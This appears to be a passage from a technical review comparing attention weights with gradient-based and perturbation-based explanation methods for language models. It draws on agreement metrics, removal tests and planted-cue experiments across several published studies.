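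With several layers, the Jacobian is a product of one factor per layer. The expanded product contains the direct effect of each attention layer, plus terms for routes in which information moves from s to an intermediate position u and then to t. Rollout is meant to include such routes. Maiorca and colleagues leave them out and argue that they change the ranking little if attention is spread evenly over the intermediate positions. They acknowledge that the spread can't be exactly even in a left-to-right model, where early positions always receive attention from more places. They also argue that the indirect routes should be weak, because if the matrices of successive heads were randomly oriented, a model whose heads are a sixteenth of its width would have indirect terms about a quarter as large as the general upper bound. Trained heads that work together are not randomly oriented, so this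 argument makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. The expansion also omits the MLP blocks, although they transform what the heads have moved.

Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, two models that make nearly the same predictions must have similar Jacobian scores. If attention tracks the Jacobian, this would explain why unrelated models attend to the same words. The training history of one model fits this explanation. Its agreement with four fully trained models stayed near zero until it could predict text better than a table of word-pair frequencies, then rose to 0.84. But the theorem doesn't cover attention, and the only evidence linking attention to the Jacobian is a measured correlation. Attention scores are also more alike across models than gradients are. Across 16 models, agreement with the average of the others was 0.86 for attention without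 vector lengths, 0.77 for the size of the gradient and 0.66 for gradient times input.

None of these figures is about explaining a single prediction. A token in the middle of a 2,000-token document receives attention from about a thousand later positions, and its score averages over all of them. If the model's last word depended on a different part of the text, the scores would barely change. Explaining that word would require the last position's row of weights, and the study doesn't test whether single rows agree across models or with gradients.

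The documents range from court opinions to computer code, but the models performed the same task on all of them, predicting the next token. A test of stability across tasks would keep the document and change the instruction, for example from summarising a review to judging its sentiment, and then compare the attention from the answers.

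## Whether agreement with gradients is a fair test of attention

A weak correlation between attention and gradients counts against attention only if gradients correctly identify which words matter. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as "ground truth", and they said that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They argued only that both measures have a clear meaning, and that attention's poor match with both should worry people who rely on heatmaps.

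Other researchers went further and took a rise in the correlation as a sign that attention had become more faithful. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation". It assumes that an ideal ranking of the words exists and that a method is better the closer it comes to that ranking. Nobody knows the ideal ranking, so researchers have to use an established method in its place. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that this makes sense only if the established method is nearly ideal.

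### Do the other methods agree with one another?

Neely and colleagues compared attention with integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, and compared those five methods with each other. LIME hides random sets of words, runs the model on the remaining words and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the words' scores. DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a baseline input and passes the differences back to the words. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP adapt integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, to estimate Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the word is added to the text, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added.

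They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT three times each on five datasets and scored 500 test texts per run. For DistilBERT, they condensed the attention maps with rollout. The table gives the mean tau between attention and the five methods, and among the five methods. It leaves out the two pairs that share most of their computation (integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP).

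| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention with the five | BiLSTM, among the five | DistilBERT, attention with the five | DistilBERT, among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All five | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Jain and Wallace's argument is strongest for the BiLSTM on film reviews, where the five methods agree fairly well with one another but less well with attention. It is much weaker for text pairs, where the five methods agree far less. On SNLI, attention agrees with them slightly better than they agree with one another.

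The argument fails on DistilBERT, where attention rollout has the highest average agreement with the other five methods. Rollout would be the best explanation of DistilBERT if we judged explanations by agreement, although the correlations are too low to give much support to any method.

Different definitions of importance explain some of the disagreement, but they can't explain why Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP disagree, since both estimate Shapley values. In DistilBERT the tau between them is only 0.04 to 0.18, so at least one must estimate those values poorly.

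The figures also vary between studies. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT in a BiLSTM of the same design as Neely and colleagues used. They found a tau of 0.28 on IMDB and 0.35 on SST, compared with 0.73 and 0.87 in the earlier study. The two teams used different pretrained word embeddings, which may explain part of the gap.

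### Does a model have one correct ranking?

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention. Their paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, reports low agreement among established methods and gives an example in which tau, a rank correlation, is misleading. For one SST sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and their heatmaps for DistilBERT looked much alike, but the mean tau between the methods was 0.01.

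They also doubt that an ideal ranking exists. If two words together make a hypothesis contradict a premise, it is unclear which should rank first. Several rankings might be equally faithful, and methods that each found a different one would seem to disagree.

Jukić and colleagues reject this last point. In their view, a trained model can have only one ranking of the words for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The three-word example from the first section shows why this is wrong. Contribution to the logit ranks the words 2, 3, 1, and the effect of removal ranks them 2, 1, 3. Both rankings are correct for the same model, because the ranking depends on how "importance" is defined.

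Like Mohankumar and colleagues, Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson correlation to Kendall's tau. They illustrate why with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two imaginary methods both give "great" a high score, 1.00 and 0.80. They give the other six words scores of 0.06 or less and rank them in opposite orders. Tau is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99. However, the Pearson correlation in such a sentence depends almost entirely on one word.

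For DistilBERT, agreement between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT remains low when measured by Pearson correlation instead of Kendall's tau. Across four datasets, tau was 0.10 to 0.13 and Pearson correlation was 0.20 to 0.27. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a tau of 0.12 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.19, so much of the increase comes from the difference in scale between the two measures.

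Changing the model had a larger effect. When Jukić and colleagues trained BiLSTMs with Tutek and Šnajder's penalty, which ties each encoder vector to its own word, the mean tau between saliency methods rose on all four datasets. The smallest rise was from 0.47 to 0.60 on IMDB, and the largest was from 0.37 to 0.68 on a question-classification dataset. Agreement between methods therefore depends partly on the model. If a model added up one contribution per word, many of the differences between methods would disappear.

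### Comparing only the top words

Readers of a heatmap look mainly at the darkest words, so an alternative is to check whether two methods pick the same top k words, but k is hard to choose. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that agreement is perfect by definition when k covers the whole input. Agreement by chance also depends on the length of the text. Two random selections of 5 words would share about 26 per cent of their words in a 19-word sentence but 3 per cent in a 179-word review. With a fixed k, two methods will therefore seem to agree more on short texts than on long ones, even if they are no more alike.

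A fixed k can also separate words with nearly equal scores. If the fifth and sixth words score 0.101 and 0.100, a top-five list includes the fifth and excludes the sixth. A top-five list may also include a word with a negligible score just to fill the last place.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the attribution scores to set k, the number of words selected from each text. They select a word if it scores above the average for the text and higher than both its neighbours. On natural language inference with DistilBERT, this method selected an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had marked about 4.

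For gradient times input, the rule raised agreement with the other methods by 0.10 compared with k = 1, but by only 0.02 compared with k = 4 and not at all above k = 5. Since agreement tends to rise with k, the larger gains probably come in part from selecting more words. The rule is also awkward for language because two adjacent words can't both be peaks. In "not good", it can highlight either word but not both.

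### The case for gradients

Bastings and Filippova argue that people who look at an attention heatmap usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. The intended user is typically a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Saliency methods are designed to identify those words. They generally cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, where each vector may already contain information from several words.

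They also don't think attention is more convenient, because a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method. They concede that some methods give unreliable results, and that a score for each word explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. They also think the role of attention inside a model is well worth studying.

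This is a good argument against reading BiLSTM attention as a score for words, but it does less to justify the correlation test. Jain and Wallace computed their gradients with attention held fixed, so the gradients don't cover the whole computation. Even gradients that did could give a poor answer, because a derivative describes the computation only at the current input.

### Small changes, flat outputs and baselines

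Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stress that gradients don't measure what people want to know. A gradient gives the effect of an infinitely small change to a word's embedding, but people usually care about a large change, such as removing the word. The gradient predicts the effect of a large change only if the model is nearly linear between the original and changed inputs, and ordinary training does not encourage this. The authors work for Guide Labs, which trains models designed to be interpretable from the start, so they have an interest in showing that explanations added afterwards fail, but the mathematical point holds regardless.

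Redundant words show how badly this can go. Suppose a model scores how negative a review is by

min(1, w + a) + 0.01t

where w, a and t are 1 if the review contains "waste", "awful" and "the", and 0 if it doesn't. Either of the first two words is enough to bring the first term to its maximum. For a review that contains all three, the methods give these scores:

| | "waste" | "awful" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
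| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

With both negative words present, the first term is flat, so its gradient is zero. Removing either word also leaves the term unchanged, because the other is still there. Gradient times input and leave-one-out agree perfectly, and both rank "the" first. This weakens one of Jain and Wallace's arguments, that gradients and leave-one-out match each other much better than either matches attention, because two measures can agree by sharing a weakness. Attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 would disagree with both measures while highlighting the two words that make the review negative.

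Integrated gradients handle this case well, but they depend on the baseline. In the non-mixing classifier with attention held fixed, they give word t the score

α_t (c_t − b)

where c_t is the classifier's response to the word and b is its response to the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, b = 0, and the words of the three-word example rank 2, 3, 1 as before. Now suppose the baseline is a padding token to which the classifier responds with 1. The scores become −0.54, 0.15 and −0.30, and the ranking by size is 1, 3, 2. The model and the method are the same, yet tau between the two rankings is −1.

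The choice of gradient measure matters too. Maiorca and colleagues compared 16 language models, and the mean correlation between pairs of models was 0.63 with the gradient's length and 0.48 with gradient times input.

Evidence from image models also suggests that some saliency maps depend surprisingly little on what a model has learned. Chaszczewicz describes experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who randomised the weights of trained networks and also trained networks on random labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed both checks, while others produced maps that looked much the same as before. Chaszczewicz notes that later work found the outcome depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a method that fails in one setting may still be useful in others.

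### Three scores for the same word

Lopardo and colleagues worked out what attention, gradients and LIME compute in a classifier with a single layer of transformer-style attention. For one head, c_t = θ·v_t is the classifier's response to the value vector at position t, e_t is the raw attention score before softmax, and z is the logit. Multiplying the full gradient from the first section by the embedding gives the second line below.

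Attention: α_t

Gradient times input: α_t c_t + α_t (c_t − z) e_t

LIME: approximately 1.5 × (α_t c_t − α⁰_t c⁰_t)

In the last line, α⁰_t and c⁰_t are the weight and the response at position t when every position holds the "unknown" token, which LIME substitutes for hidden words. The approximation assumes a long text with no repeated words, but it also fitted real film reviews, which do repeat words.

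Gradient times input and LIME both contain α_t c_t, the word's contribution to the logit. Attention contains only α_t, so it does not reflect the classifier's final layer.

The second term of the gradient reflects the fact that giving one word more attention leaves less for the others. In the three-word example, raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With attention held fixed, word 1 scores +0.06, so it counts slightly towards a positive prediction. Including the second term changes its score to −0.17, because extra attention to word 1 would be taken partly from word 2, which is strongly positive.

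LIME's second term depends on the replacement token. A word scores zero if it contributes exactly as much as "unknown" would, even if that contribution is large. Lopardo and colleagues therefore advise choosing the replacement's embedding carefully.

Better training wouldn't remove these differences, because the three formulas combine the same quantities in different ways. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights. That is right for learning what a word contributed, since α_t alone gives only part of the answer, but α_t is enough to show which positions a head combined.

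They also compared LIME with average first-layer attention in a six-layer transformer, using one negative IMDB review. The Pearson correlation was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. One document proves little about transformers in general, but it does show that ignoring signs can turn apparent disagreement into fairly good agreement.

### What a correlation can establish

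A high correlation can be just as misleading as a low one. Suppose the non-mixing classifier responds equally to every position, so that c_t = c throughout. With attention held fixed, the size of gradient times input is α_t |c|, which ranks the words exactly as attention does, and tau is 1. But the weights sum to 1, so the logit is

Σ_t α_t c = c

whatever the weights are. Attention passes the correlation test perfectly in a model whose predictions don't depend on it at all.

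Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of scoring inputs relies on assumptions, for example about what it means for a word to be absent or what to compare the prediction with. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. This describes the conflict between α_t and α_t c_t well, but not the one between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity and still disagree widely. It is fair to say that at least one of those two is inaccurate, though the correlation between them doesn't show which.

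A tau of 0.2 between attention and gradients shows only that they rank the words of a text differently, and the differences may be mostly among words that have little effect on the model's output. To find out which ranking is misleading, a researcher first has to decide what the ranking should predict, such as the effect of deleting a word. The researcher can then delete words and measure the effect, or train a model on texts with planted words known to decide the answer.

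## Which signal better finds the words a model relied on

Two tests directly check whether an explanation has found the words a model relied on. In a removal test, researchers delete either the words the explanation ranks highest or all the others, and check what happens to the prediction. In a planted-cue test, they train a model on texts in which they have made one word decide the answer, so they know in advance what a faithful explanation should highlight.

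Removal tests come in two versions. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and r the set of top-ranked words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r contains the words that mattered, removing them should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. The words should also be nearly enough by themselves, so the loss called sufficiency should be low. (Some papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.)

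An explanation can pass one version of the removal test and fail the other. In the review that contains both "waste" and "awful", either word is enough to make the review negative, so an explanation that highlights only "waste" has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object to removal tests partly for this reason in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), because whichever of the two words is removed first will look useless.

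Like leave-one-out, removal tests produce unnatural text, which can change the output no matter which words are removed. Serrano and Smith partly avoided this problem in their decision-flip tests by erasing attention weights instead of words, but erasing weights tests which vectors the classifier used rather than which words the model relied on.

A partial remedy is to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared raw comprehensiveness scores with a test against random sentences in 120 settings where the units were whole sentences of a model's written reasoning. The two disagreed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable but the random comparison was not.

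### Attention against gradients in seven language models

The main experiment in *ICE* applies the random comparison to attention and gradients in seven open-weight models: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LFM2 (2.6 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English tasks are classifying sentiment in short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), sentiment in full reviews (IMDB), natural language inference (e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label), and classifying news by topic (AG News). Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts from each dataset.

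1. Rank the tokens by attention, averaged over all layers and heads, or by gradient, and keep the top 20 per cent.
2. Delete the other 80 per cent, or replace them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out tokens on a list of known label words.
3. Compute how much of the prediction survives, (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)), where s is the model's score for its answer and s(∅) is that score for an empty text.
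4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens.
5. Record the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

This is a sufficiency test. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", which score 0.72 alone, so they keep 79 per cent of the full text's gain over the empty text. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets of words, the win rate is 92 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the explanation does no better than chance.

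The table gives the win rates with deletion, attention first and gradient second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
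| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

Attention finds the words a model relied on better than gradient saliency does in 25 of the 28 pairs. On the short sentences, it does better in every model, by 10 points on average. On the long reviews, the gap is small for most models and averages 4 points, although it is still 14 for DeepSeek.

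Neither signal is reliable. On average across the table, attention beats random words in 64 per cent of comparisons and the gradient does so in 55 per cent. Llama 3.1's attention scores 85.2 per cent on inference but 47.5 per cent on news topics, so the same signal can be very good on one task and useless on another. The gradient has the best single result in the table, though, at 97.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 on inference.

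The explanation did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 settings, 14 using the gradient and 4 using attention. About half of the 18 are close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain them, since some of the confidence intervals in *ICE* reach more than 5 points either side. Others are clear failures, such as GPT-2's gradient on inference, at 29.5 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty found that in these cases the gradient often ranks function words at the start of a sentence highest. In several short reviews full of words like "gorgeous" and "heartfelt", Llama 3.1's gradient selected "a" and did worse than every random set.

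Attention may have an advantage only in this kind of model. In BERT, which reads in both directions, attention and the gradient performed equally well on SST-2. On IMDB, the gradient did significantly better than a random choice of words for 57 per cent of the reviews, while attention did so for 33 per cent.

### The replacement can decide the winner

All the figures in the table come from deleting the unselected words. Replacing them keeps the text's original length but adds words that may have their own meaning. In the earlier example, replacement turns "gorgeous" and "seductive" into "gorgeous a seductive an", and only 39 per cent of the prediction remains instead of 79.

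On inference, the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention drops from 86.4 per cent with deletion to 42.6 per cent with replacement, which is worse than guessing. The gradient's win rate hardly changes, from 83.7 to 83.4 per cent. Attention therefore looks slightly better than the gradient when tested by deletion, but far worse when tested by replacement.

For Qwen on inference, attention's win rate is almost the same with deletion (77.3 per cent) as with replacement (77.5 per cent). In five of the 28 attention settings, however, the choice between deletion and replacement moves the win rate across 55 per cent, the paper's threshold for positive evidence. On long reviews, replacement raises attention's win rate in four of the seven models, by more than 20 points in both Llamas. Deleting four-fifths of a long review probably damages it so badly that good and bad selections become hard to tell apart.

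Nobody can say which method of removing a word is correct, because no version of the text lacks the word and is otherwise just as natural. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both methods and trusting a result only where they agree. That seems right, though two methods can share a flaw, and whether they agree depends on which ones are included. On 100 SST-2 sentences, GPT-2's attention beat its gradient by 59.8 to 52.8 per cent when words were deleted. When an "unknown" token replaced each word instead, the gradient scored higher, 22.0 to 12.9 per cent, and both were far worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty discard the token method for language models because it makes their outputs degenerate.

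Seemingly minor choices, such as the prompt's wording and the share of tokens kept, can also change which signal scores higher. On the inference task, attention led the gradient by 49 points with GPT-2's original prompt and by 71.5 with one rewording, but trailed by 2.7 with another. GPT-2 answered only 31 to 34 per cent of these questions correctly, as expected from guessing among three labels, so the scores show what influenced the model's guesses, not how it did the task. For LFM2 on French film reviews, keeping the top 10 per cent of tokens put attention ahead by 76.6 to 60.2, while keeping the top 20 per cent put it behind by 64.0 to 66.9.

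### Removal tests that control how much text remains

Huang and Chan compared the same two signals with a gentler form of removal, setting each token's embedding to zero with a probability that depends on its importance score. They then measured how much the model's output distribution changed.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in an earlier version of this test by checking how many words it left in place. A method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text than one that scores most words near zero. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17, so random scores got a better sufficiency result than attention (0.132 against 0.052, where higher is better). Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores until every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and take the area under the resulting curve.

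The experiment used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), with attention read from the last layer only. The five datasets were IMDB, SST-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and two on which the models write longer answers. On sufficiency, the two signals were nearly tied, and both beat random scores. In one model, the averages were 0.493 for attention, 0.500 for the plain gradient and 0.427 for random scores. In the other, they were 0.461, 0.467 and 0.365.

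In one model, the gradient averaged 0.878 on comprehensiveness, well ahead of attention at 0.768 and random scores at 0.779. That lead came entirely from BoolQ, and attention was slightly ahead over the other four datasets, 0.567 to 0.543. In the other model, attention led the gradient by 0.507 to 0.490, with random scores in between. On SST-2, removing the words that either signal ranked highest changed the output less than removing random words did, in both models.

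So attention's clear advantage in *ICE* doesn't appear here. The two studies read attention from different layers and remove text differently, and either difference could be the reason.

In 2020 the standard advice favoured gradients. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient methods with LIME, Shapley values and deleting single words. It tested them on inference, film reviews and tweets, using a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. It measured faithfulness by masking the top-ranked words in steps of 10 per cent and tracking how fast performance fell. It combined this with four other properties, such as agreement with human annotations and whether similar models get similar explanations. A gradient method came first or second for every model and task.

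The study didn't include attention, so it can't show that gradients are better than attention. It does show that the results depend heavily on how the derivative, which is a vector, is turned into a single number. For BERT on inference, gradient times input had an overall score of 0.796 with the length of the vector and 0.364 with the average of its entries, in which positive and negative entries cancel.

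### Human judgement is no substitute

Basu and Chakraborty used e-SNLI to test whether explanations that people find sensible also do better in removal tests. For each text, they measured how far the top 20 per cent of tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as the reason for the label. This overlap was unrelated to the win rate in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with all six correlations, for attention and gradients, between −0.02 and 0.04. With 351 to 493 texts per correlation, the experiment could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but one that weak would not be useful.

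Atanasova and colleagues also found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily agree well with human annotators. A model can rely on different words from a person and still reach the same answer. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider planted cues important because, unlike human annotations, they establish which words the model relied on.

### Planted words and BiLSTM attention

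Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with an attention layer reached more than 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles.

A faithful heatmap should put nearly all of its weight on the articles. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3 per cent of the attention on average. Articles make up 7.9 per cent of the words, so attention spread evenly over every word would have done almost as well.

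Two harder versions put a decoy in each review. The articles in one half of the review depended on the label, and those in the other half were all changed to a randomly chosen word.

| Share of attention (share of words) | Articles that decide the label | Decoy articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in first half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Cue in second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

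With the cue in the second half, the decoys received as much attention as the words that decided the label. With the cue in the first half, the average was better, but the standard deviation over the 11 runs was 25.7 points. The first model that Zhou and colleagues trained on this version attended almost exclusively to the right articles. A heatmap from that model alone would have looked perfect, but further runs, with equally accurate models, didn't repeat the result.

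This may be because the encoder mixes information between positions, so attending to any position that has picked up information about the articles works equally well. Models that have to select a few words and classify using only those did much better on the simple version of the task. Zhou and colleagues set them to select between 7 and 15 per cent of the words, and all but one included nearly as many articles as that limit allowed.

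Zhou and colleagues tested gradients only on images, where they planted marks such as a watermark. None of the five saliency methods, including the plain gradient, consistently put most of its score on the planted region.

### Accurate models with misplaced attention

Attention can also mislead when the encoder does no mixing. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies models whose attention layer scores each part of the input separately and averages the parts directly. Each input has nine parts, one of which determines the label. In the paper's three main examples, which use points in a plane instead of text, the trained model was 100 per cent accurate but gave the deciding part the highest weight in only about 70 per cent of inputs.

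Each example goes wrong differently.

- The attention layer mistakes one of the three classes for background. Inputs of that class produce an unusual average, and the classifier learns to recognise it.
- The attention layer is too simple to separate the deciding parts from the rest, and the classifier compensates for its mistakes.
- The classifier is powerful enough to read the label from a nearly uniform average, so it succeeds before the attention layer has learned where to look.

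In the first and third cases a correct attention layer was available, and training didn't find it because training rewards only the right label.

Pandey and colleagues also built inputs from nine small photographs. Accuracy was about 95 per cent, and ordinary softmax attention picked the right photograph 80 per cent of the time. Sparsemax raised this to 91 per cent. When the model averaged vectors from a hidden layer instead of the images themselves, which is closer to how text models work, softmax and sparsemax both picked the right photograph 86 per cent of the time.

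### Planted words and gradients

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested gradients on text with a similar method in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, but kept most of the original data so that the model would still learn its normal task.

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the dataset and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens, and set the labels by the rule. These copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
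3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts where only the planted tokens predict the label. The first should get nearly everything right and the second should be guessing.
5. Check whether the planted tokens come top in the first model's importance scores.

In step 4, the models scored at least 99.7 per cent with the planted data and 50 per cent without it, so there is little doubt about which words determined the predictions.

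They used three rules. In the first and simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token affects the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the rule, based on the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others.

| | SST-2, one token | SST-2, two together | SST-2, order | IMDB, one token | IMDB, two together | IMDB, order |
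|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In BERT, the length of the plain gradient finds the planted words almost perfectly, while gradient times input usually misses them. In the bidirectional LSTM, gradient times input is mostly better. A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token rule suggests that the method finds only one of the tokens.

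Whether gradients find the right words therefore varies, even when the right words are certain. The success in BERT is impressive, but it comes from the simplest kind of cue, one or two unusual tokens that fully decide the label. Real evidence in a review is weaker and spread over more words. Integrated gradients, which should cope better with flat outputs, did worse in BERT than the plain gradient, and their results changed with the baseline. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, so their table has no attention results to compare with those of Zhou and colleagues.

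### One decisive example in a prompt

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) compared attention with gradients on tasks where the correct explanation is known. They gave language models a list of examples that all fit two rules, except for one example that fit only the correct rule. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule might be to add two letters or to double them. A single example, "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. If the model then correctly turns "i" into "iii", it must have used that example, so a good explanation should rank it highest.

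The six models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them for the tasks and counted only the questions that the models answered correctly. An example's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. With ten examples in the prompt, the chance of guessing the decisive one is 10 per cent.

Removing each example in turn most often found the one that settles the answer, as expected, because the answer is ambiguous without it. Among methods that remove nothing, the length of the gradient often beat attention weights and integrated gradients. This is the opposite of the pattern in *ICE*. One difference is that Ye and colleagues used the gradient of the gap between the right answer and the answer under the other rule. The gradient could therefore pick out what distinguishes the two answers, while an attention weight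 is the same whichever answer one asks about.

No method worked well on every task and model. Some failed even when the model only had to look up a letter in a list of letter–number pairs and repeat its number. Gradient methods also tended to do worse in larger models, so they may do even worse in models larger than those tested.

### Irrelevant passages and sentences

Two further studies of language models insert irrelevant text and check whether it gets a low score. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, then asked the question. In GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, integrated gradients and attention rollout both gave more weight to the story than to the marked evidence, and rollout did worse in all four models. Only the ranking of the methods is usable, because the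 paper reports scores as high as 5.10, although its formula can't produce a score above 1.

The design puts rollout at a disadvantage, because rollout favours early tokens and the irrelevant passage always comes first. It is also less certain than in the planted-word tests that the model used the relevant passage at all, since it may be able to answer a question such as where photosynthesis mainly takes place from what it learned in training.

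Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems. They measured the share of real sentences that received roughly their fair part of the total score. Their main comparison didn't include attention alone, but multiplying integrated gradients by attention lowered this share in all four models they tested: from 0.55 to 0.52 in Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, from 0.16 to 0.15 in Llama 3 with 8 billion, from 0.38 to 0.35 in Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and from 0.58 to 0.41 in Qwen 3 with 8 billion.

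A removal test on the same problems ranked the methods differently. On the planted sentences, integrated gradients did better in three of the four models than a method that scores each sentence by replacing it and measuring the change in the output. In the removal test, the replacement method did better in three of the four. It had an advantage there because it computes its scores by almost the same operation that the test uses.

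### Which models these tests can cover

Computing attention weights or gradients requires access to a model's internals, so all of these comparisons use open-weight models, most of them small. The models in *ICE* have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion, and Huang and Chan also tested a Llama with 70 billion.

Users can't draw either heatmap for a model available only through a company's servers, but they can still resend a prompt with part of it removed. Basu and Chakraborty did this with closed models, removing sentences of written-out reasoning instead of words, for one or two dollars per model and task.
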